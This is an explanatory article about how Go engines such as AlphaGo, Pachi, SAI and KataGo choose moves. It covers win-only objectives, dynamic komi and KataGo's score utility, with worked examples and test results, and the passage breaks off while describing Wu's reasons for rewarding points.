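# Human-like play in Go engines: why developers make strong programs easier for people to follow and use

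## How Go is scored, how engines choose moves, and what "human-like" can mean

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than two thousand years ago. A Go engine is a program that plays the game and analyses positions. Engines overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017, and people now use them as opponents, as training partners and to review their own games. Strength alone does not make an engine good for these uses. An engine that wins nearly every game may still give points away for no visible reason, or play on long after the result is clear. "Human-like play" loosely describes several different ways developers have addressed such problems. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how Go is scored and how engines choose moves.

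### Territory, komi, handicap and rank

The players take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19×19 grid cross, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent occupies the last empty point next to it. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other, and the empty points that a player's stones enclose are that player's territory.

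Go has two common scoring methods. Under area scoring, used in China, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point they enclose. Under territory scoring, used in Japan, a player scores the enclosed empty points plus the stones they have captured. The two methods usually give almost the same result.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the open-source engine KataGo, gives 7.5 points as the typical komi. If Black finishes with 184 points by area and White with 177, komi raises White's score to 184.5, and White wins by half a point. The half point prevents ties, and players can raise or lower komi to even out a game.

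When the difference in skill is larger, the weaker player takes Black and places handicap stones on the board before White's first move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game and won the next two. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that the two stones were worth about 17 points. It also reported that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

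Amateur ranks count down from around 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. The difference in rank between two amateurs is roughly the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs for an equal chance of winning. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates a one-dan advantage between amateurs on KGS, an online Go server, with about a 79% chance of winning a game without handicap.

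### How a game ends

A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can neither do this nor escape is usually dead, meaning that the opponent could capture it, though people rarely play the moves out. Late in the game there are often empty points that border both colours and are nobody's territory. Players call these neutral points by their Japanese name, dame.

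A player with nothing left to gain passes, and two passes in a row end play. The players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them from the board and count the score. Course notes from the University of Alberta describe this agreement as a way to save moves, because both players can see which groups the opponent could capture and don't need to play out the captures.

Programs need more mechanical scoring rules, and they usually use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which *The game of Go* sets out in ten numbered sentences. The game ends after two consecutive passes, and each player scores their stones plus the empty points that connect only to their colour. The players don't have to agree on which stones are dead, because every stone still on the board counts as alive.

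The difference can be large. Suppose a black wall surrounds ten points, nine of them empty and one holding a hopeless white stone. Two people would remove the stone and give Black ten points. Under a literal reading of Tromp-Taylor, White scores one point for the stone, and the nine empty points count for neither player because they connect to both colours, so the margin changes by eleven points. Black can prevent this by capturing the stone before passing. Under area scoring, the extra moves don't lower Black's score, since a black stone inside the wall is worth the same point as the empty crossing it fills. Under territory scoring, each extra move fills one of Black's own points, which lowers Black's score relative to White's unless White plays a move in reply.

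KataGo's rules document shows how much work it takes to replace human players' agreement about dead stones with moves. For territory scoring, it adds two "cleanup" phases after the passes. In the second, players receive one point of compensation per move so that they can capture dead stones without losing points. For training under area scoring, Wu more simply removed the need to capture stones inside territory that would be safe however many moves in a row the opponent made.

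Tromp and Taylor let players agree on dead stones after two passes, but they put this in the comments rather than the core rules. Taylor defends this by saying that the core rules are what a computer or a game theorist needs, while the comments cover matters people care about out of "convenience, impatience, and a desire (usually) to play with physical equipment." Training a program on the core rules alone gives it no incentive to take the comments into account.

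### How an engine chooses a move

The basic design dates from AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but it published the method, and open-source engines such as Leela Zero followed from 2017. David Wu released KataGo in February 2019. The current release, 1.18.2, is from August 2026, and volunteers still donate the computing time used to train its networks, according to KataGo's training site.

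The core of such an engine is a neural network that takes a board position as input and produces two main outputs. The first is the policy, a probability for each possible next move, calculated before the engine reads ahead. The second is the value, an estimate of the result, which users usually see as a winrate, the probability that a given player will win from this position.

The two outputs can come from different kinds of training. Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy on 30 million positions from games on KGS, until its top choice matched the human expert's move 57.0% of the time in games it had not seen. They trained the value network on games the program had played against itself. KataGo's main networks use no human games. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the network plus search plays better than the network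 alone, so the developer has the combination play itself many times, trains the network to predict what the combination did, and repeats the process with the improved network.

Because of this training, a winrate forecasts how the game would end if both sides continued at roughly the engine's own level. Before the first move of the deciding game in July, Shin led by 18.5 points and had a 99% winrate, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. He had already lost one game from the same two-stone start. The winrate is also only an estimate. Wu points out in the interview that a solved position would show a certain win, a certain loss or an exact balance, so 70% means the system is still unsure. Some estimates are badly wrong, and KataGo has had particular trouble with groups that loop back on themselves in a ring.

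Engines then test the network's initial estimates with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of possible continuations one position at a time. On each pass, the engine follows the most promising moves from the current position until it reaches one it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and adds the result to the running average of every move along the way. Developers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions examined.

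What counts as "most promising" is a matter of arithmetic. In Wu's paper, KataGo follows the move with the highest total of

V + 1.1 × P × √(all visits so far) ÷ (1 + N)

where V is the move's average value so far, P is its policy probability, and N is the number of visits it has already received. The second part is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has neglected. It shrinks as N grows, so over time the evidence in V outweighs the first impression in P.

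Take an invented position with three candidate moves and 100 visits spent so far, and treat V simply as the winrate.

| Move | Policy | Winrate so far | Visits so far | Winrate plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% | 50 | 0.65 |
| B | 30% | 55% | 35 | 0.64 |
| C | 10% | 61% | 15 | 0.68 |

The next visit goes to C, which the policy had ranked last. If the three winrates stayed the same, by 1,000 visits C would have received about 625, A about 215 and B about 160. AlphaGo played the most-visited move, which here would be C. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest winrate, because a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck. KataGo normally plays the most-visited move too, but it also uses the lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate of each move's value.

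In this plain form, the calculation leaves out the size of the win, the customs of the game and what a person would do. The table would be the same if A kept a 20-point lead and C kept a 2-point lead. KataGo's actual V also includes a term for points, called the score utility.

### Four meanings of "human-like"

Someone who asks for a more human-like engine may want it to stop playing what players call slack moves, which give away points without changing who is expected to win. A person who is comfortably ahead will often still take the larger of two endgame moves out of habit and pride. A program could stop playing slack moves and still be strange in every other respect. It could fight for the last half point in every game, open with moves no professional had considered, and keep playing until it had captured every dead stone instead of passing.

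The complaint may also be about manners, such as passing when the game is over, accepting that obviously dead stones are dead, and resigning when there is no hope. AlphaGo had some of these manners, although its training ignored the margin of victory. The training signal was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so winning by half a point was worth as much as winning by thirty. Its developers had set it to resign once its chances of winning fell low enough, and it resigned the one game it lost to Lee Sedol, as a professional would have.

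In the third and most literal sense, a human-like engine chooses the moves a person of some rank would choose. KataGo's Human SL network does this. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes it as trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. Accurate imitation conflicts with saving points, because a faithful copy of a 10-kyu player has to make that player's mistakes, and some of those lose far more points than any slack move.

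The last meaning concerns how an engine describes a position. One club player might tell another that "Black is ahead by six points, and the lower left is White's", and the other could check this by counting, which wouldn't work for a win probability such as "Black has 74%". KataGo's network predicts the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board, so it can provide the kind of description that players can check. Wu added these outputs mainly to speed up training, since a network trained only on who won isn't shown which part of the board it misjudged. They can also help people follow a position, even when the engine recommends a move that no club player understands.

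Developers and players disagree about which of these an engine should provide, if any. Some think it should play only to win, because any other goal interferes with finding the best move. Others think it should try to win but also take points and manners into account, since people judge a game by more than its result. Some would rather it imitate people, so that learners face the moves and mistakes that occur in real games. Others would leave its play alone and work on explaining it.

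## The case for playing only to win

AlphaGo was designed to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. This matches the rules of Go, under which a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor that learned without human games, had the same objective, and so did Leela Zero.

During the match against Lee Sedol, one of AlphaGo's developers explained that if one line of play wins by 20 points with 80% probability and another wins by 1.5 points with 99% probability, AlphaGo chooses the second. A person who wanted to win would do the same if they could trust the figures. People usually can't calculate these probabilities, so they count points instead and treat a big lead as a sign that the game is safe. Supporters of win-only play see no reason for an engine to rely on this substitute when it can estimate the probability of winning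 directly.

### Why score was a worse reward

Developers also had a practical reason to prefer wins. The Monte Carlo Go programs of the 2000s had no neural networks. They judged a position by finishing the game many times with largely random moves and averaging the results. These quick simulated games are called playouts, and the developer had to decide what to average.

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone originally averaged points. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom wrote that "the value of a simulation is the score of the game." The program played well enough to win a small online tournament. A rival program, MoGo, counted each playout, or simulated game, as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly briefly justified this by calling the 0/1 result "much more robust"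 than the territory score. MoGo led a ranking of 142 programs on the small 9×9 board from August 2006. It also had better playouts, so the ranking doesn't show how much the change of reward helped. Coulom's later slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, describe picking the move with the best winning rate.

Averaging points can go wrong. Suppose Black can either defend a small lead or try to capture a large white group.

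| Move | Results of the playouts | Average margin | Winrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 90% win by 3.5 points, 10% lose by 6.5 | +2.5 | 90% |
| Attack | 30% win by 61.5 points, 70% lose by 8.5 | +12.5 | 30% |

A program that judges moves by their average points will attack the white group and lose most of its games. Each playout in which the group dies adds as much to the total as seventeen wins by 3.5 points. Random playouts make this worse, because a random opponent often fails to save a group that any competent player would save. Counting wins and losses instead of points reduces the problem, because a capture of any size counts as at most one win.

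Neural networks evaluate positions better than random playouts do, but a search that averages their estimates can still have this problem. In *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues warned that if AlphaGo Zero's method used the score as its reward, a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who started Leela Zero, was a co-author.

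Close games cause a different difficulty. Turning a half-point loss into a half-point win changes the score by one point, and so does turning a 30.5-point win into a 31.5-point win. Training a network only to predict the score gives both changes equal weight, even though only the first changes the winner. The network could predict scores to within a point or two and still pick the wrong winner in many close games. In their second paper, *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues argued, without testing the claim, that score was unlikely to succeed as a reward because a single point can change the winner and make training unstable.

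### What people saw when AlphaGo was ahead

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 167 looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance. Lee resigned 44 moves later. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, said the program had rated its chance of winning as high since midway through the game, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. An Younggil, an eight-dan professional, suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo is better seen as "a declaration of victory."

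When Michael Redmond, a nine-dan professional, reviewed games AlphaGo had played against itself, he often saw the winning side's lead shrink from 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left to half a point at the end. The moves that reduced the lead never lost the game, and Redmond attributed them to the program's objective, which was to win by any margin. Morandin and colleagues cited moves 210 and 214 of a published AlphaGo game as examples of suboptimal endgame play and explained them the same way.

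The engine sometimes gives up a point or two for safety, for example when it closes off a complicated fight. But in a settled endgame the smaller move is often no safer than the larger one, and the engine has no basis for choosing between them.

When V is the plain winrate, the difference between two winning moves can have little effect on the search formula in Wu's KataGo paper. Suppose one move keeps a 20-point lead and a 99.6% winrate, while another keeps a 2-point lead and a 99.5% winrate. The first move's advantage in V is 0.001. If the policy gives the first move 20% and the second 30%, and each has received 20 of the 100 visits so far, the formula's exploration bonus favours the second move by about 0.05, fifty times as much. If each move kept receiving a fifth of the visits, the search would need about 300,000 visits before the gap between the bonuses shrank to 0.001.

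The policy won't necessarily favour the move worth more points either, because AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero learned their policies from earlier searches that also didn't take the margin of victory into account.

### When the engine is behind

A losing engine has the same difficulty telling moves apart, and the results can be worse. In *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš (2011) compares a Monte Carlo program with a strong human player who is far behind in a handicap game. The human usually plays patiently and waits for the weaker player's mistakes, while the program picks the move with the highest winrate, however low. Ideally that move would be a clever trap, but it tends to be the one that the random playouts evaluate least accurately, so the opponent can refute it easily.

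Better evaluation didn't remove the problem. In the game AlphaGo lost to Lee, it made a mistake at move 79. Its evaluation took some time to show that it was losing, and its play then became noticeably bad, plausibly because it estimated its winrate against an opponent of its own strength. Patient play might have recovered the game against Lee, but it would have looked hopeless against another AlphaGo.

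In a handicap game, the engine is in this state before it has played a single move. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* lists engine estimates for the start of handicap games. These are some of its figures with half a point of komi, which is common when Black has handicap stones:

| Handicap stones | Black's lead in points | Black's winrate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 32.1 | 99.6% |
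| 4 | 47.3 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59.9 | 100% |
| 9 | 107.3 | 100% |

With five or more handicap stones, the winrate rounds to 100%, although each extra stone adds 11 to 13 points to Black's lead. An engine could therefore win back 30 points as White, or lose 30 as Black, with almost no change in its winrate. Baudiš considered the problem especially troublesome for Black, because programs often took Black in exhibition games against professionals, and people judged computer Go partly by those games.

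Maximising points would not necessarily solve this. A perfect player giving a large handicap knows that every move loses against perfect replies. If it tried to lose by as little as possible, it might accept a small, certain gain in one corner when a human teacher would start a complicated fight elsewhere, expecting the weaker opponent to make mistakes. Neither the winrate nor the score accounts for those mistakes if the engine calculates them for an opponent as strong as itself.

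### Dynamic komi

Before AlphaGo, Go players who followed computer Go proposed a remedy called dynamic komi, which keeps the win-only objective. The program changes the komi it uses in its own calculations until the game looks closer to even, then tries to win under the changed komi. The real komi stays the same, and the opponent doesn't need to know about the adjustment. Typical versions adjust the komi when the program's winrate leaves a middle band, such as 40–60%.

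Suppose a program is choosing between a move that leaves it 20 points ahead, with a winrate of 99.3%, and one that leaves it 18 points ahead, with a winrate of 98.9%. With 1,000 playouts per move, random variation would often produce a gap of 0.4 percentage points. If the program gives its opponent 19 imaginary points, the first move leaves it one point ahead and the second leaves it one point behind. If the winrate follows the same S-shaped curve, the two moves then win about 56% and 44% of the playouts. That gap is between five and six times the typical random error, so the program can reliably find the larger move.

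Many programmers objected that a false komi makes the search less accurate, and they had no rigorous way to decide how large the adjustment should be. Some programs, including Many Faces of Go and Aya, used it anyway. Petr Baudiš tested several versions in Pachi, his open-source Monte Carlo program, and describes three of them in his thesis.

The simplest version applies only to handicap games. When Pachi takes Black, it starts by giving White 7 imaginary points for each handicap stone and reduces this steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, Pachi plays as though White had 42 extra points at the start and 21 at move 100. Baudiš put the value of an extra handicap stone at about 14 points, so the imaginary points offset only about half of Pachi's advantage.

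Another version adjusts komi using the average score of recent playouts. If Pachi is winning by 15 points on average, it moves komi towards the value that would cancel that lead. It makes large corrections early in the game and much smaller ones later.

Baudiš's preferred version adjusts komi according to Pachi's winrate. If the winrate rises above 50%, komi moves one point in the opponent's favour, and if it falls below 45%, komi moves one point in Pachi's favour. Pachi makes these changes several times while choosing a single move. A further rule, which Baudiš calls a ratchet, stops komi from jumping back and forth near the end of the game. If Pachi gives away a certain number of imaginary points and its winrate then falls below 45%, it never gives away that many again. Pachi can also take up to 30 imaginary points when it is losing, but stops once the game is about 95% complete, because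 otherwise it might never resign.

Baudiš tested these versions on the full 19×19 board. One opponent was GNU Go, an older program with a conventional design, and the other was Pachi itself with a different komi method or none. Most games gave Pachi only 3.6 minutes in total, which allowed him to play enough of them to measure small differences. In even games, the results were:

| Pachi's komi method | Opponent | Pachi's time per game | Games won |
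|---|---|---|---|
| None | GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 27.3% ± 3.2% |
| Score-based | GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 26.3% ± 2.0% |
| Winrate-based | GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 29.0% ± 2.6% |
| Score-based | Pachi, no method | 3.6 minutes | 46.0% ± 2.0% |
| Winrate-based | Pachi, no method | 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4% |
| Winrate-based | Pachi, no method | 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2% |
| Winrate-based | Pachi, no method | 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4% |

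Against GNU Go, the differences were too small to separate from chance, though Baudiš believed the improvement was small but real, based on other tests he ran during development. Against ordinary Pachi, the winrate-based version was clearly ahead, and the score-based version was slightly worse than making no adjustment.

Handicap games showed a larger benefit. When Pachi took Black with up to six stones against GNU Go, both the simple handicap and winrate-based versions of dynamic komi improved its results considerably. When Pachi took White and gave stones to GNU Go at level 1, only the winrate-based version helped. Even with dynamic komi, Pachi as Black did worse against full-strength GNU Go than GNU Go's level 1 did with the same handicaps. Baudiš cautioned that this comparison might be misleading because it relies on games between two versions of GNU Go.

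The tests also weakened the programmers' main objection, that changing komi in the middle of a search mixes results from different komi values in the same tree. Baudiš found that this did little harm. In the journal version, Baudiš (2011) conjectured that search trees can tolerate changes to the evaluation during a search.

Baudiš soon moved away from the winrate-based version of dynamic komi. In *Pachi*, a set of slides from November 2011, he and Gailly wrote that it had "seemed promising, but scaling problems" had appeared. They had switched to a handicap-based komi meant to keep the winrate between 80% and 85%, which they described as great in handicap games and "point-hungry" in the endgame. They also asked other researchers to avoid self-play experiments, which had supplied the clearest evidence that dynamic komi helped in even games. The case for the technique is therefore stronger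 in handicap games.

Years later, people testing Leela Zero were still interested in Pachi for this reason. In *LZ variable komi*, a forum user named Vargo reported that Pachi had beaten GNU Go in a nine-stone handicap game and guessed that dynamic komi might be responsible. This is weak evidence, because it was a single game and by then Pachi could also use a neural network.

Leela Zero could not easily adopt dynamic komi. A playout ends with a finished board, so a program can count the score and apply any komi. AlphaGo and Leela Zero had value networks that estimated the winrate directly, and Morandin and colleagues point out that these networks had been trained only with a komi of 7.5. The networks couldn't properly handle even 6.5, which is also common in professional games. Dynamic komi needs a network that accepts different komi values, as KataGo's does.

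### Are slack moves mistakes?

Go players argued about AlphaGo's endgame on the forum Life in 19x19 in the days after the Lee match. In the thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), Bill Spight claimed that maximising the difference in territory generally maximises the chance of winning. Another player objected that greed can be punished, and Spight answered that a player whose greed is punished hasn't maximised the difference. Spight's argument works if both players can see every consequence, since the largest possible margin is then a win whenever a win is possible. But it doesn't work when a player has to choose under uncertainty, as in the earlier example, where the attack has the higher expected margin but loses 70% of the time.

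Spight had a better argument about later errors. A one-point mistake loses the game for a player who has let a lead shrink to half a point, but not for one who is 20 points ahead. Someone in the thread replied that the program's winrate estimate already accounts for this risk. Spight responded that the estimate can be wrong.

Blind spots are the most serious problem for win-only play. Suppose an engine gives two moves the same 99% winrate, one with a 2-point lead and the other with a 20-point lead. If the engine has a blind spot that costs it 5 points in one game out of fifty, it loses those games with the 2-point lead but still wins them with the 20-point lead. The winrates don't reflect this difference, because the blind spot affects both estimates. Another contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* therefore suggested choosing the larger margin whenever two winrates are nearly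 equal, as a buffer against such errors.

A supporter of win-only play can accept that the engine's estimates are sometimes wrong and still defend the objective. If the engine misjudges a group, the developer should improve its judgement. Rewarding points as well would lead the engine to trade a slightly lower chance of winning for a larger margin, even in positions it evaluated correctly.

Professionals who think they are ahead may also reduce uncertainty instead of maximising points, as a six-dan amateur in Tokyo pointed out in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*. Spectators usually accept this from a professional because they can see the danger the player is avoiding. With AlphaGo, they often couldn't see any danger, and sometimes there was none. Because people habitually protect their lead, spectators expected the larger move and called the smaller one careless.

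Strictly defined, a mistake in Go is a move that turns a won game into a lost one, or at least makes a loss more likely. A slack move that does neither is correct play. When AlphaGo turned a 2.5-point lead into a half-point win, it gave up two points that had no value under the rules.

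## The case for making the engine care about points

An engine can put most of the weight on winning and a little on the margin. It will then still choose a likely win over an unlikely one, but when two moves win about equally often, it will tend to pick the one that wins by more points. Programmers first tried this with random playouts. SAI and KataGo later did it with neural networks, in two quite different ways.

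### The margin as a tie-break

The playout version includes the margin in the value of each simulated game, which would otherwise be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. About 90% of the value still comes from the result, and 10% comes from an S-shaped function of the margin that rises smoothly from 0 for a crushing loss to 1 for a crushing win. A programmer named Brian described the method on the Computer-go mailing list in March 2019, in a reply to Wu's announcement of KataGo. He recalled that it first appeared in Pachi and wrote that it had also worked in his own program.

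With this split, a half-point win is worth about 0.95, an enormous win is worth 1, and a half-point loss is worth about 0.05. Turning a loss into a win adds at least 0.9, while enlarging a win adds at most about 0.05. In the earlier choice between a risky attack and a safe defence, the attack is now worth at most 0.37 and the defence at least 0.81.

In the method Brian called "point-diff-as-tiebreaker," a large enough margin can make up for a gap of five or six percentage points in winrate between two moves that nearly always win. A strict tie-break would use the margin only when the winrates were equal. SAI and KataGo also trade some winrate for a larger margin.

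### How SAI aims for a larger win

SAI is a modified version of Leela Zero. It still counts only wins, but it can ask whether it would win under a less favourable komi. To make this possible, Morandin and colleagues replaced the network's single winrate with two numbers, α (alpha) and β (beta), which describe a curve. If the player to move receives x bonus points, that player's winrate is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

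In an ordinary game, x is the komi, which is positive for White and negative for Black. α is the number of points by which the player to move is expected to lead before komi. When x equals −α, it cancels the lead and the winrate is 50%.

β is the steepness of the curve, and it measures how settled the game is. A player who leads by 10 points after komi has a winrate of 73% if β is 0.1 and 99.3% if β is 0.5. In their earlier paper, Morandin and colleagues estimated that β ranges from about 0.01 at the start of a full-sized game to about 10 at the end. At 10, a single point of komi can move the winrate from about 1% to about 99%.

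The network learns this curve from only the winner and komi of each game, not the score. One such result can't distinguish a small, safe lead from a large, uncertain one, so the developers needed games with many different komi values. Starting every game with an extreme komi would have produced strange positions, so they had SAI branch its games instead. After a game ends, the program can return to a position where one side was ahead, change the komi until the network rates the position as even, and play on from there. For the 9×9 board, each position had a 2% chance of starting a branch, and training used two complete games for every branch.

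Once SAI has the curve, it can evaluate moves under a range of imaginary komi values. Two settings, λ (lambda) and μ (mu), fix the ends of the range. A setting of 0 means the real komi, and a setting of 1 means the komi that would make the current position even. SAI averages the winrate between the two ends. Take a position with a β of 1 in which one move keeps a 10-point lead and another keeps an 8-point lead:

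| Settings | What SAI evaluates | Move keeping 10 points | Move keeping 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | Winrate at the real komi | 99.995% | 99.97% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | Average from the real komi to an even game | 93.1% | 78.7% |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | Winrate as if the game were even | 50% | 11.9% |

The moves have nearly the same ordinary winrate, but their averages differ by 14 percentage points and still give some weight to the real komi. With both settings at 1, the engine always treats the game as balanced and plays for every point.

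Dynamic komi has the same aim, but Pachi had to find its adjustment by repeated correction during the search, while SAI calculates it from the curve. SAI also fixes the range before it explores a line of play. If it recalculated the range after each move, a blunder in that line would lead to a more generous komi, which would hide part of the damage.

### What SAI's tests found

Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks on the 9×9 board, with 1,000 visits per move and 400 games for each setting. The opponents included the same networks and a much weaker one, which they judged to be stronger than a strong amateur but below professional level. These are the average results when the strong networks played White:

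| λ, μ | Games won against an equal opponent | Average winning margin | Games won against the weakest opponent | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 61.8% | 11.4 | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| 1, 0 | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| 1, 0.5 | 50.8% | 16.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| 1, 1 | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

SAI could more than double its winning margin against the weak opponent while losing less than one extra game in a hundred. Against an equal opponent, it won noticeably fewer games with each increase in margin. The margins exclude lost games, so the more aggressive settings look somewhat better than they were.

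The results were much worse when SAI played Black against an equal opponent. A komi of 7.5 slightly favours White on this board, and Black won only 30.0% of games even with both settings at 0. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, Black won 11.5%, and with both at 1, Black won 0.5%. When SAI is behind, the same settings give it imaginary bonus points, so it overestimates its chances and may never take the risks it needs to win.

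A simple rule restored most of the lost wins. Morandin and colleagues had SAI use λ and μ only when its winrate was above a threshold of 50% or 70%. With λ at 1, μ at 0 and the 70% threshold, Black's winrate against an equal opponent returned to 32.0%, and its average winning margin was still 3.4 points above the original. White won 64.3%, compared with 69.2% when playing only to win. The rule was less effective with more aggressive settings. With λ at 1, μ at 0.5 and a 50% threshold, White beat the weakest opponent by an average of about 36 points but won 90.7% of games, still 6.5 percentage points below the original.

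SAI could win by larger margins and still make slack moves, so the developers also asked two strong amateurs to look for them. They took 20 games that SAI had won as White against the weakest network and 20 that Leela Zero had won against the same network, and removed the players' names. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of the SAI games and 11 of the Leela Zero games. The average margins were 16.0 points for SAI and 6.3 for Leela Zero. Each sample came from a set of 200 games, of which SAI had won 194 and Leela Zero all 200. The comparison involves two different programs and few games, but it fits the pattern in the table of cleaner but slightly fewer wins.

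SAI's results in nearly hopeless games were mixed. The developers gave the weakest network two handicap stones, a very large advantage on a 9×9 board, and partly offset them with a komi of 6.5. Setting λ to 0.5 raised the win rates of two strong networks from less than 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%. The third strong network didn't improve, a λ of 1 brought no further gain, and results with less extreme handicaps were inconsistent.

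When SAI played people, its developers set λ and μ to 0 because their main goal was to win. SAI won all three games against Hayashi Kozo, a six-dan professional, but the developers noticed that it appeared to play suboptimal moves once it was ahead. They suggested using nonzero values in future games with people, for both competition and teaching.

### KataGo's score utility

KataGo's network predicts the final score directly, so the engine can reward points without changing the komi. Morandin and colleagues had doubted that score alone would work as a reward, but wrote that KataGo's combination of winrate and score "could be a promising approach."

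Wu defines two utilities, which are numbers for how good a result is. If x is the final margin after komi, from the player's point of view, then

u_win = sign(x), which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss

u_score = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ b)

KataGo tries to maximise the sum of the two. The constant c sets how much points matter, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score at which u_score is zero. The arctan function gives an S-shaped curve that levels off in both directions, which keeps u_score between −c and +c. Dividing by b makes 9 points on a 9×9 board count as much as 19 points on a 19×19 board.

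Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score its network predicts for the current position. If it is 20 points ahead, a move that keeps the 20-point lead has a score utility of zero, and a move that cuts the lead to 12 has a negative one. Without this step, a player with a big lead would be far out on the flat part of the curve. With c at 0.4 on a full-sized board, a point near the centre of the curve is worth about 0.013. If the centre stayed at zero and the player led by 60, another point would be worth only about 0.001, and the engine would again have trouble telling moves apart.

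The final score x is uncertain during the search, so KataGo averages u_score over the possible scores. Its network predicts an average and a spread for the final score, which the engine treats as a bell curve, and it uses a table calculated beforehand to save time. It then adds the average u_score to the expected value of u_win. The engine averages these totals along the lines it has explored to get V, the move's value in the search formula described earlier.

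The shape of the curve determines which gains KataGo pursues. A winrate of p gives an expected u_win of 2p − 1, so each percentage point of winrate is worth 0.02. With c at 0.4 on a 19×19 board, and ignoring spread, gains above the predicted score have these values:

| Points above the predicted score | Score utility | Equivalent winrate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.123 | 6.2 percentage points |
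| 20 | 0.207 | 10.3 percentage points |
| 40 | 0.287 | 14.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.352 | 17.6 percentage points |

On Wu's curve, 100 points are worth less than three times as much as 10, rather than ten times as much, so a remote chance of capturing half the board adds little to a move's value. The penalty for large losses levels off in the same way, so a remote chance of disaster doesn't make the engine avoid a good move. Wu chose this shape to encourage simple, likely gains.

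Averaging over the spread of possible final scores strengthens this effect. A certain gain of 8 points has a score utility of about 0.10, but an average gain of 8 points has a utility of about 0.05 when the final score has a standard deviation of 30 points.

### A worked example

Suppose KataGo is 20 points ahead on a full-sized board, with c at 0.4. Move A wins 99.5% of the time and leaves KataGo 12 points ahead. Move B wins 99.0% of the time and keeps the 20-point lead. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the score has no spread.

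| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Winrate | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Expected u_win | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Points relative to x₀ | −8 | 0 |
| u_score | −0.101 | 0.000 |
| Total | 0.889 | 0.980 |

A win-only engine would choose A, but KataGo chooses B. The 8 extra points are worth about 0.10, which equals about 5 percentage points of winrate, so KataGo would keep choosing B until B's winrate fell to about 94.4%.

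The score utility also helps with the near-tie described earlier, in which a win-only search could spend a very long time on a move that gave up 18 points. It adds about 0.19 to the difference between the two moves, nearly four times the exploration bonus that favoured the smaller move.

### The current default weights

KataGo now splits the score utility into two parts. Its example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, gives winning a weight of 1.0, a "static" score term a weight of 0.10 and a "dynamic" score term a weight of 0.30. The static term is centred on an even score, so it always rewards a larger lead, though less and less as the lead grows. The dynamic term is centred on the predicted score, like the single term in Wu's paper.

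KataGo sets the dynamic term's centre by moving the predicted score 20% of the way back towards zero, up to a limit, so an engine that predicts a 20-point lead uses a centre of 16. The file also sets a scale of 0.75, which narrows the curve. These changes barely affect the result in the worked example, since the dynamic term alone separates the two moves by about 0.10.

The shifted centre affects how KataGo treats risk. With the centre at 16, a 20-point lead is on the side where the curve levels off as the score rises. Gaining 8 points adds about 0.08 to the dynamic term, while losing 8 subtracts about 0.10. For a player who is 20 points behind, gaining 8 points adds about 0.10 and losing 8 subtracts only about 0.08. The setting therefore makes KataGo play slightly more cautiously when it is ahead and take slightly more risk when it is behind, as strong human players tend to do.

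### Why Wu rewarded points

Wu's explanation changed between versions of his paper. His March 2019 draft gives three reasons, and the first two concern training.

One reason to reward points was to improve the ownership map, the network's estimate of which stones are safe. A win-only engine that is far ahead may let the opponent capture a group it could easily have saved, because the loss doesn't change the winner. The network then trains on a game in which a group that should have been safe died, and its map becomes less accurate. Rewarding points gives the engine a reason to save the group.

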